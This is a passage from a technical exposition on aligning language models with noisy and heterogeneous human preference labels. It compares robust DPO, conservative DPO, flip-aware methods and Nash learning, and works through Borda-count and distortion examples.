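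This is rescaled recovery, and it holds for any number of responses and any reference policy. However, it recovers IPO's clean-label target, which can differ from the intended optimum even when annotators make no mistakes.

### Robust DPO

DPO needs a change to its loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (*Provably Robust DPO*, 2024) looked for a loss that a developer can compute from the recorded labels but equals, on average, the DPO loss on the annotator's actual choices.

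Let L be the DPO loss for the choice she made, and M the loss for the opposite choice. The developer can compute both numbers for any pair but doesn't know which is which. Suppose she adds a times the loss of the recorded label to b times the loss of its reverse. If the annotator did not slip, the total is aL + bM. If she slipped, it is aM + bL. The average over slips is

( (1 − ε)a + εb ) · L + ( εa + (1 − ε)b ) · M

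To make this equal L, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. The solution is a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which gives the *robust DPO* loss:

[ (1 − ε) · loss(recorded label) − ε · loss(reversed label) ] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the robust loss multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 4/3 and subtracts 1/3 of the loss for the reverse label. On average, the coefficient of L is then 0.8 · 4/3 − 0.2 · 1/3 = 1, and the coefficient of M is 0.2 · 4/3 − 0.8 · 1/3 = 0. The expected robust loss therefore equals L, so the loss is unbiased. This holds for every candidate policy, so with unlimited labels, minimising the robust loss recovers exactly the policy that DPO would learn from clean labels.

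Robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight that DPO gives each label, which is 1/3 at ε = 0.2. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes a flipped label push the policy harder in the wrong direction. Because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, the added weight offsets the effect of the flips on average.

The same construction works for training a separate reward model and for other losses, including IPO's. Applying it to IPO's squared loss gives the ordinary IPO loss plus a constant, with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε, as in the correction derived above.

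### The assumptions and the error bound

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error that remains with a limited number of labels. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that ε is constant, below 0.5 and known to the developer, and that rewards and policy parameters are bounded. For the bound on reward they also assume that the policy is *log-linear*, which means that only the weights on a fixed set of features change, as if training adjusted just the last layer of the language model. The reference policy must produce responses that vary in all of these features. If the sampled pairs cover the features well, then with high probability the tuned policy's expected reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most an amount of order

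√κ / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) · √( d / n )

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, d is the number of parameters, κ measures how well the reference policy covers the features, and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest point within the permitted range. The bound approaches zero as n grows. The paper's bound on the parameters of a general neural network has an extra term that does not vanish with more labels, so the guarantee is weaker for a language model trained in full.

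To keep the bound the same when labels are flipped, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is about 1.6 times the data at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

These multiples compare two upper limits on the error, so the true multiple may differ. It is easy to calculate for a single pair with many labels. At ε = 0.2, estimating a preference near 50% to a given precision takes 2.8 times as many labels as it would without flips, which matches the bound. A 90% preference takes 5.9 times as many, and a 99% preference takes 46 times as many. The multiple rises because a near-unanimous preference can be estimated from few clean labels, but with flips the developer has to detect one genuine dissenting choice per hundred labels among about twenty flipped ones.

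With few labels, the correction can also overshoot. Suppose a pair has ten labels and nine agree. DPO settles on a preference of 90%. Robust DPO at ε = 0.2 corrects for flips by solving p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p for p, which gives (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or 117%. No policy can match that, so the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows without limit. A pair with a single label always has this problem, even under DPO, but DPO's gradient with respect to the gap fades as the gap grows, while robust DPO's keeps a constant term. The theory rules out unlimited growth by assuming bounded parameters, but in practice the developer depends on stopping training in time and on other pairs that move the same parameters the other way.

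The choice of ε matters for the same reason. In the example with responses A and B, the true flip rate is 0.2 and the recorded preference for B is 74%. The table shows the policy the developer gets if she assumes other rates.

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference for B | B's share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 74% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.20 (correct) | 90% | 69% |
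| 0.25 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.30 | above 100% | 100% |

If the developer assumes too low a flip rate, part of the damage remains. Too high a rate can be worse, because the policy eventually stops producing A, whatever the value of β. The assumed rate is safe only if it is below the smallest minority share among the recorded preferences, which the developer can't see if each pair has one label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for part of an open-source training library, lists robust DPO as a standard option, for which users have to supply the flip probability.

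### Label smoothing

An older remedy, *conservative DPO*, uses the same two losses with a plus sign:

(1 − ε) · loss(recorded label) + ε · loss(reversed label)

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing. It treats each recorded label as correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, and trains on both versions in that proportion. But the mistaken flips have already moved the recorded preference toward 50%, and smoothing moves it further. If the true preference is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped, the recorded preference is 74%. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.2 then trains the model toward 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.74, or 64%.

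Smoothing helps with single labels by giving each one a finite target, a reward gap of 1.39 at ε = 0.2. This prevents infinite reward gaps, much as IPO does. It guards against overconfidence but doesn't correct flipped labels.

Conservative DPO and robust DPO are easy to confuse. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes one setting, "label_smoothing", that supplies the noise probability to both. Raising it makes conservative DPO more cautious but robust DPO more aggressive.

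A third approach is to keep DPO's principle of making the recorded labels as probable as possible, but to include the flips in the calculation. If s is the probability that the candidate policy's implied rewards give to the recorded choice, the loss for a label is

−log( (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s) )

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive conservative DPO as an upper bound on this loss, and they criticise both as biased because neither averages out to the DPO loss on clean labels. The bias changes the value of the third loss, but with unlimited labels and the correct ε, that loss is still lowest at the true preference, where the predicted share of labels matches the recorded share. The table compares the methods on the example with A and B and shows the weight each gives to a label that agrees or conflicts with the current policy.

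| Loss at ε = 0.2 | Fitted preference for B | B's share after tuning | Weight if s = 95% | Weight if s = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Conservative DPO | 64% | 31% | −0.15 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | 90% | 69% | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| Likelihood with flips | 90% | 69% | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Robust DPO and the likelihood with flips reach the same policy, but they weight labels that contradict the policy in opposite ways. Robust DPO makes its largest updates on these labels. The likelihood with flips gives them almost no weight, because a label that is very improbable under the policy is probably a mistake. This makes training steadier when the policy is mostly right, but when the policy strongly favours the wrong response in a pair, it also discounts the labels that would correct it.

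### Why the labels do not reveal the flip rate

All of these corrections require ε, which cannot be determined from the labels for a pair. Suppose that 74% of an unlimited number of labels favour B. The annotators might have a 74% preference for B and never mislabel, an 80% preference and mislabel 10% of the time, a 90% preference and mislabel 20% of the time, or a 100% preference and mislabel 26% of the time. In the example above, the intended optimum would give B a probability of 42%, 50%, 69% or 100% respectively.

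Asking the same people again can't by itself separate slips from weak preferences. If choices and slips are independent each time, two answers to the same pair agree with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 62%, under all four explanations.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the developer doesn't see the 74%. She might see a single vote for A and want to know whether it was a slip. With a true preference of 90% for B and ε = 0.2, 69% of the votes for A are slips. With a true preference of 60%, only 27% are, so a developer who "corrected" every vote for A would mostly be overwriting what the annotators meant.

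Many labels can contradict the underlying reward even when none are flipped by mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them favoured the response with the lower reward. Reported noise rates are therefore hard to use as values of ε. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes another robust training method, cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40%, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones.

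Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on how accurately a flipped label can be detected. If the true reward gap g is known, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the best possible test still errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(|g|)), which is 25% for a 75% preference and 10% for a 90% one. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of about log n. For a million pairs, the gap would be 13.8, meaning the annotator would choose the other response once in a million times.

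Estimating the overall flip rate, ε, is easier than finding the individual flips if the developer assumes that one reward function explains all the pairs. The developer can then treat pairs with similar reward gaps as repeated labels of the same comparison. As the gap grows, the share of labels that favour the better response approaches 100% without flips and 1 − ε with them. If 20% of labels still favour the worse response when the gap is very large, ε is about 0.2.

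This works only if the data include such obvious pairs. For small gaps, flips at ε = 0.2 look almost the same as a noisier annotator whose gaps have all shrunk to 58% of their size:

| True reward gap | Labels favouring the better response, 20% flips | Labels favouring the better response, gaps shrunk to 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| 1.00 | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| 4.60 | 79.4% | 93.5% |

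It also depends on the logistic curve being right, since noise with frequent extremes could produce some of the same disagreement on obvious pairs.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this approach on comparisons between structures. The method fits the reward on one part of the comparisons and estimates the flip rate on another. Using the same comparisons for both underestimates the rate, presumably because a flexible reward function can fit mistaken labels as if they were preferences. Language models are flexible enough to make this a serious concern. The paper also tests the estimator by reversing a known share of labels, from none to 20%. With human labels, this kind of test can check whether the estimate rises by the right amount, but not whether it started at the right level.

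Even when annotators share a reward, the developer can identify the flip rate ε only by assuming that it is below 0.5, meaning that people usually record the preference they intend. Without that assumption, an annotator who records the wrong label 20% of the time can't be distinguished from one who has exactly the opposite rewards and records the wrong label 80% of the time, because both produce the same data.

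Luo and colleagues make a stronger assumption of this type. Their method gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means the label is trusted, ½ means it is uninformative and 0 means it is reversed. Without a constraint on the weights, any reward function could fit the data, because the method could reverse every label that disagreed with it. A penalty therefore keeps most weights at exactly 1. They prove that, in a linear model, the method finds the reward up to scale if training starts from a roughly correct fit and true preferences grow ever closer to certainty as the dataset grows. The second condition removes most of the ambiguity between weak preferences and mistakes, because an annotator whose preferences are all strong contradicts herself only by mistake.

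A developer who can collect new data has simpler options. She can include test pairs on which any attentive reader would agree, such as a sensible reply and a string of random words, and count the errors. The error rate on these pairs measures ε directly if annotators make mistakes equally often on ordinary pairs. She can also show annotators each choice right after they record it and ask whether they meant it, which catches wrong clicks but not careless reading.

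### A flip rate for each pair

Annotators probably slip more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose their true preference is 90% on each of two pairs, but they slip 5% of the time when the responses are short and 35% of the time when they are long. The recorded preferences are then 86% and 62%. Correcting both with robust DPO at the average slip rate of 20% gives 110% for the first pair, which sends the reward gap to infinity, and 70% for the second, which is still far below the true 90%.

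*FA-DPO* (flipping-aware DPO), from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a separate rate for each pair. It assumes that annotators first choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that outside factors, such as distraction or tampering, then reverse some of the labels. The flip rate is a logistic function of features of the pair:

ε(pair) = σ( ω₀ + ω · h(pair) )

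The features h describe the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implied rewards. For each, FA-DPO uses a combined level for the two responses and the size of the difference between them. Longer or less probable responses should be harder to judge. The coefficients ω are learned in training. The policy's loss uses the likelihood with flips from the previous table, with ε(pair) in place of the constant. If the estimated flip rate exceeds 0.5, training moves the policy against the label. Once the language model has learned some general patterns, training fits the flip model first, then alternates between the flip model and the policy.

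Xu and colleagues prove that their loss on flipped labels has the same minimum as the usual loss on clean ones. The proof assumes that the flip rate of every pair is known and that none equals 0.5. Luo and colleagues accordingly describe FA-DPO as consistent only if its model of the flip rate is right. A second theorem shows that training converges quickly to the correct flip model, but it assumes that the correct preferences are known, and its proof requires them to stay some distance from 50%. Neither theorem covers a developer who starts out without knowing either the preferences or the flip rates.

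The recorded preference of 62% for the pair of long responses fits either a strong preference with many slips or a weak preference with none, and long responses might well be both harder to judge and closer in quality. FA-DPO should strengthen the preference to 90% in the first case and leave it at 62% in the second. Only the restricted form of the flip model can favour one explanation over the other. The implied reward gap is one of the flip model's features, so the model can also attribute slips to exactly those pairs on which annotators have weak preferences.

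The features are also the same whichever response the label favours, so the model can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long texts, but not that those mistakes tend to favour the longer text. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows for this by giving each pair two flip rates, one for each possible true preference. Each recorded preference then depends on three unknown numbers, the two flip rates and the probability of the true preference. The paper notes that even the recorded preference probability is usually unknown.

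## Theory: uneven errors, shifting criteria and mixed annotators

When a prompt has only two responses, DPO can match the recorded preference exactly, whatever produced it. With three or more, there may be no set of rewards that matches every pair, so DPO can only approximate the recorded preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting rewards rank responses by Borda count, the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the dataset.

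The proof rests on a condition used earlier, that the fitted rewards r must reproduce each response's overall win rate in the labels. For every response y with Borda count B(y),

average over y′ of σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = B(y)

A response with a higher Borda count must have a higher predicted win rate (the left side), and because σ is increasing, its fitted reward must also be higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the condition to Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry later rediscovered independently.

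The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a reward function that can take any value for any response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to DPO and allows some responses to appear more often than others, as long as both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. DPO's implied reward then ranks the responses by Borda count.

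If annotators flip labels by mistake at a constant rate below 0.5, the differences between Borda counts all shrink by the same factor, as the previous section showed for IPO. The order stays the same, so DPO ranks the responses as it would with clean labels. This holds for any number of responses, even with mixed annotators. However, the Borda order is not always the intended one.

### A response that is hard to judge

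Suppose an annotator compares three explanations of a tax rule. Explanation a is correct but technical, b is a readable simplification, and c is plainly wrong. On reflection she ranks a over b over c. She almost never confuses b with c, but when a is in the pair, its technical language makes her choose almost at random. The table shows her choices, the rewards that DPO fits to them if all pairs are equally common, and the tuned policy for a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

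| Explanation | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Borda count | Fitted reward | Tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 | 29% |
| b | 49% | – | 99% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 58% |
| c | 49% | 1% | – | 0.33 | −0.78 | 13% |

In every pair, most labels favour the response she prefers. DPO still ranks b first, because b wins nearly all of its comparisons with c, while a wins just over half of its comparisons. Exact, rescaled and ordinal recovery therefore all fail. Improving recovery can also fail. If her intended rewards for a, b and c are 10, 1 and 0, the average reward falls from 3.67 under the reference policy to 3.47 under the tuned policy.

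Collecting more labels would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise. A developer who knew the flip rate for each pair could correct for the flipped labels, as the previous section explained, but those rates can't be worked out from the labels themselves.

IPO makes the same mistake because it uses Borda counts directly. The example also violates the strong transitivity that Chen and colleagues require for their guarantee, because a would have to beat c at least as often as b does. They prove that when one response beats each of the others, no fixed way of sampling responses makes IPO rank it first for every set of preferences. For any particular set, however, some way of sampling does. In the tax example, both IPO and DPO rank a first if c makes up less than about 2% of the sampled responses. But the developer must already know something about the preferences to know that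 c should be rare.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that seems to contradict this, which is that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair, a response that wins every comparison has the best possible record. But a single label may differ from the annotator's usual preference. If she labels each of the three tax pairs once, response a wins both of its comparisons 26% of the time, and response b wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time.

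The fit goes wrong in this example because her judgements of one response are noisier than her judgements of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit keeps the intended order when the random part of her impression is independent between responses and has the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution's shape. They also ran a simulation in which the distribution differed between responses. Each response had an average value between 0 and 1. Responses with an average below 0.8 were always worth that average, and the rest were worth either double their average or nothing, with equal probability. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda counts, which rank a response worth 0.9 on average level with one worth 0.4.

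### Changing one's mind and disagreeing with others

Let z stand for the hidden context of a label and r(y, z) for the reward of a response in that context. If the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model in each context, the recorded preference is

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) = average over z of σ( r(y₁, z) − r(y₂, z) )

The formula is the same whether z is a person, a day or a set of instructions. Suppose one annotator wants short answers on three days out of four and long ones on the fourth. Her labels have the same overall distribution as those of a crowd in which three-quarters of people always want short answers and the rest always want long ones. DPO adds up the losses of the labels regardless of who gave them or when, so it learns the same policy from both.

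However, the developer may want a different policy when one annotator shifts between two standards than when a crowd is divided between them. A single annotator can decide on reflection that one of her standards was a mistake, but a crowd has no shared judgement that could resolve its disagreement.

Developers can also create hidden context. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines labels from annotators who chose the more helpful response and annotators who chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving the harmful answer.

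| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses *distributional preference learning*, the paper's method for detecting hidden context. It learns a range of possible rewards for each response, and the cautious score is a value near the bottom of that range. A response that is both very helpful and very harmful gets a wide range and so a low score. With the average of the range instead, the same model scores the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time. The ranges can also alert a developer to hidden context. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the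 mixture. These figures all describe how reward models score responses, and the paper did not tune an assistant on those models.

### Strong preferences lose weight

When several people or standards count, the intended reward is often defined as the average of their rewards. Shirali and colleagues use this definition and give an example in which DPO ranks responses differently from the average reward. In the example, three equally common types of user read summaries. Type A strongly favours long ones, type B strongly favours short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The last two columns assume a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1.

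| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Borda count | Intended optimum | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 | 49% | 32% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 | 2% | 36% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 | 49% | 32% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count, but it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. A developer would need about 100,000 labels of one such pair to tell this from an even split with reasonable confidence. The lead would vanish if type C valued the medium summary at 0.95 instead of 1. The reversed order is therefore fragile, but a second failure is more robust: DPO barely distinguishes between the lengths, although the average reward clearly favours short and long summaries.

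Another of their examples has a wider margin. Nine users in ten slightly prefer one response, giving it a reward of 1 and the alternative 0.5. The tenth finds the majority's choice offensive and gives it −10, and the alternative 0.5. The average reward is 0.6 higher for the alternative. But the minority supplies only a tenth of the labels, however strongly it objects, so 56% of the labels favour the majority's choice and DPO ranks it first.

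Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same effect as a change in how much weight each person gets. They assume that rewards are a weighted sum of features and that feature differences within pairs are normally distributed. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's rewards, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. The variance on a pair is 0.25 for someone who picks one response half the time, and about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time. Doubling an already strong preference roughly halves the weight, so the person's influence levels off but doesn't disappear. This is a milder effect than Aouad and colleagues describe when they conclude that the method ignores the people with the most extreme preferences.

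If response *a* has a higher reward than response *b* for every type of user, then *a* is more likely than *b* to beat any given opponent, and so has the higher Borda count, whatever the mixture of users. The fitted reward is guaranteed to preserve this order only if the reward function is unrestricted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a proof by Ge and colleagues that a Bradley-Terry fit with linear rewards can rank *b* above *a* even when every voter ranks *a* above *b*.

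### Dependence on the sampled pairs

The average reward of a response doesn't depend on what else is in the dataset, but its Borda count does. Shirali and colleagues take two equally common types of user and three responses:

| Response | Type A | Type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The preferences of the two types of annotator almost cancel out when they compare y₁ with y₂, so comparisons with y₃ decide the ranking. If y₁ and y₂ are sampled equally often, DPO correctly puts y₂ first when y₃ makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but puts y₁ first when y₃ makes up 4%. The Borda counts of y₁ and y₂ differ by less than 0.001 in both cases, but with uniform sampling y₁'s lead grows to 0.017.

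Surprisingly, if both types in the example become twice as noisy under uniform sampling, DPO puts y₂ first again. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps and flat for large ones. More noise moves the gaps onto the straight part, where a preference that is twice as strong produces nearly twice the lead in votes. This kind of noise therefore makes a mixed crowd's labels more informative about its average reward, although the developer needs more of them.

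Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test how common such reversals might be. In one question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. With uniform sampling, C had the highest Borda count, although it was each group's second or third choice. D had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

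Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing how often each pair of answers was sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of those 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The car question was chosen as an illustration. The rewards are estimated from multiple-choice answers, so these percentages may not carry over to conversations with an assistant.

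### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Changing the loss can't solve the problem with the same data. In the offensive-response example, 56% of the labels favour the response that a tenth of the users hate. A population in which everyone mildly prefers that response, by a reward gap of 0.24, produces the same labels. The average reward favours opposite responses in the two populations, but a developer who doesn't know who gave which label can't tell which population produced the labels.

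Shirali and colleagues prove this in general. If there are at least two responses and two types of user, and choice probabilities vary continuously with reward, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. Nor is any algorithm guaranteed to do better than chance in every population. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a similar result for annotators whose individual choices never vary.

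Aouad and colleagues replace the missing information with the assumption that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every enthusiast there is an equally strong opponent. The majority then prefers whichever option in a pair has the higher average reward. Their *sign estimator* fits rewards whose order matches as many labels as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps between rewards. It ranks the tax explanations correctly because most labels in every pair favour the better one. It still puts the medium summary first because the preferences in that example are not symmetric.

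In a simulation that used artificial personas based on real users and did not enforce the symmetry assumption, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The symmetry assumption alone guarantees only that the estimator recovers the order of the responses. Aouad and colleagues prove that if rewards are also a weighted sum of features and the sampled pairs are varied enough, the estimator recovers the average reward up to a positive factor (rescaled recovery). The developer then has to choose β without knowing that factor.

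### Two labels from the same person

A little information about annotators goes some way towards a repair. Shirali and colleagues approximate the recorded preference by

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ ) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ · σ″(Δ) · V

where Δ is the average reward gap, V is the variance of that gap between people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO in effect uses only σ(Δ). For the medium summary against the short one, Δ is −0.33, which by itself predicts that the medium summary wins 42% of the time. With V = 3.56, the extra term raises the prediction to 49%, close to the true 50.3%. The corrected method can therefore read a nearly even split as a modest average preference for the short summary combined with wide disagreement.

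We can work out V when the same person gives two labels, but not from single anonymous labels. Suppose that 75% of labels favour the short necklace answer. If every annotator has the same 75% chance of choosing it, they will choose it twice in a row 56% of the time. If three-quarters of annotators always choose it and the rest never do, the figure is 75%. In practice, nobody has to label the same pair twice. A model can learn how one person's choices are correlated from many sets of two different comparisons, and then predict how that person would label a repeated pair.

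The correction works only if the hidden context stays the same for both labels. If an annotator's standard changes from day to day, two labels from the same morning reveal how much her standard varies, but two labels from unrelated days agree only as often as random inconsistency would produce, so the correction misses the shift.

In a simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses, while the intended optimum favoured responses on either side of them. The corrected loss moved the policy towards the optimum. A stronger correction than the theory implies moved it closer still, which suggests the approximation captures only part of the effect.

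### Unanimous labels

With a label from every type of user on every pair, exact recovery becomes possible again. The method relies on a convenient property of the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that all n types choose y₁ is the product of their separate probabilities, and the same is true of y₂. Dividing one product by the other gives

P( all choose y₁ ) / P( all choose y₂ ) = exp( sum of the n reward gaps )

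The log-odds among unanimous labels are thus n times the average gap. All three types agree on the medium summary 2.5% of the time and on the short one 6.9% of the time. The log-odds are therefore −1, and dividing by three gives the correct average gap of −0.33. Shirali and colleagues use this in a version of DPO that multiplies the implied reward gap by n and trains only on unanimous pairs.

The method discards all other pairs, which make up 91% of the total in this example. The paper proves that, with more than three types, any loss must discard every pair with a disagreement if it recovers the intended optimum and depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. The recommended alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, and relabel the pairs accordingly. This uses all the data, but the developer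 has to know which type each annotator belongs to and train several models.

They tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta. Three simulated types of user relabelled the HH-RLHF pairs: one preferred long texts, one short texts and one medium-length texts.

| Labels | Reward model agrees with average reward | DPO agrees with average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One random type per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
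| Unanimous | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The improvement is 4.3 percentage points in both columns. It doesn't reflect any harm from discarding data, because the experiment drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed. The difference between the columns is much larger than the improvement. Since theory predicts the same ranking for a reward model and for DPO, something other than the mixture of users must account for most of DPO's errors here.

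### Cyclic preferences and Nash learning

Sometimes a crowd has no ranking to recover. Suppose three annotators compare a brief, a thorough and a friendly answer, which they rank as follows:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Thorough | Friendly |
| 2 | Thorough | Friendly | Brief |
| 3 | Friendly | Brief | Thorough |

Three annotators can rank brief, thorough and friendly answers so that two prefer brief to thorough, two prefer thorough to friendly, and two prefer friendly to brief. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this pattern, the Condorcet paradox, to show that no reward function can represent such majorities, since the reward for a brief answer would have to be higher than itself. One annotator who applies the three rankings on different days leaves the same cycle in her labels, although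 the paper holds that an individual cannot have cyclic preferences.

If the dataset samples the three answers equally, each has a Borda count of 0.5, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If half of the sampled responses are friendly and the other two kinds make up a quarter each, the thorough answer ranks first because it beats the friendly one. The ranking then reflects only the mix of responses in the dataset. Chen and colleagues add that cycles can make the policy oscillate instead of settling during repeated tuning, if each round draws its responses mostly from the latest model and updates it too aggressively.

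*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't estimate a reward, as a symmetric game between two policies. The payoff is the probability that a policy's response beats its opponent's, and the solution is a policy that no permitted opponent beats more than half the time. For the cycle, with no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the solution gives each answer a probability of one third. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that the solution must mix responses whenever no response beats all the others.

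Since the opponent can be any permitted policy, the solution doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the dataset, as long as the developer can estimate the preference for every pair. In the tax example, Nash learning without a penalty always gives explanation a, which beats each of the others 51% of the time. It also always writes the medium summary, because a 50.3% majority prefers it, whereas DPO at β = 0.1 writes it 36% of the time. Nash learning handles cycles and uneven sampling but, like a majority vote, gives no extra weight to strong preferences.

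The method is also harder to run because the developer has to solve for two opposing policies instead of one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites an experiment on summarising text in which a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons with a model trained by RLHF. Nash learning trains a model to win comparisons, so the result doesn't show that readers were better off on average.

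### How much average reward a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as the highest average reward that any permitted policy could earn, divided by the average reward that the method's policy earns, in the least favourable population and with unlimited labels. A method with a distortion of 2 might earn only half the average reward that was possible. They assume that each person's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency k, the inverse of the noise scale s used earlier.

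If each person labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) · ( 1 + e^(−k) ) / ( 1 − e^(−k) )

Their proof constructs a population in which a small minority gives one special response a reward of 1, while everyone else slightly prefers all the other responses. They choose the size of the minority so that annotators split evenly on every pair of responses. The labels then look the same whichever response is special, so with many responses the developer has almost no chance of finding it.

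Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Without a penalty, their distortion is at most D², and for large k it is at least about k, twice the limit.

| Consistency k | Best response chosen over worst | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
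| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as annotators become more consistent, for the reason that more noise helped in the example with types A and B.

Limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't change the guarantee for Nash learning, whose policy is then compared with the best one within the same limit. Under that limit, the worst case for RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

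The exponential case needs a dataset full of a response that the reference policy almost never produces. The fit is then accurate mainly on that response and can be wrong about the two that the tuned policy has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the responses come from the reference policy, as they usually do for DPO.

Average losses can be much smaller than these limits. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. Their method, which gives different groups different policies, reduced this to 1.08. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite that the limit on KL divergence allows.

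### Whether average reward is the right aim

Shirali and colleagues defend the average on the grounds that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 5 to all of one person's rewards changes none of her labels, so it shouldn't change the group's ranking either. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards have this property. This requirement rules out, for example, choosing the response that is best for whoever is worst off. Suppose Ann's rewards for two responses are 0 and 1, and Ben's are 2 and 1. That rule picks the second response, but it picks the first if we add 5 to Ann's rewards, even though her labels stay the same.

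The argument leaves open how to weight annotators, because labels let us estimate each person's rewards only in units of that person's own noise. If Ann and Ben have equal and opposite preferences but Ben's judgements are twice as noisy, his estimated reward gap is half the size of hers, and a plain average of the estimates favours Ann's preference. Gölz and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a common scale and the same k for everyone. With real annotators, weighting the estimates equally gives more influence to people who judge consistently, whether or not they have more at stake.

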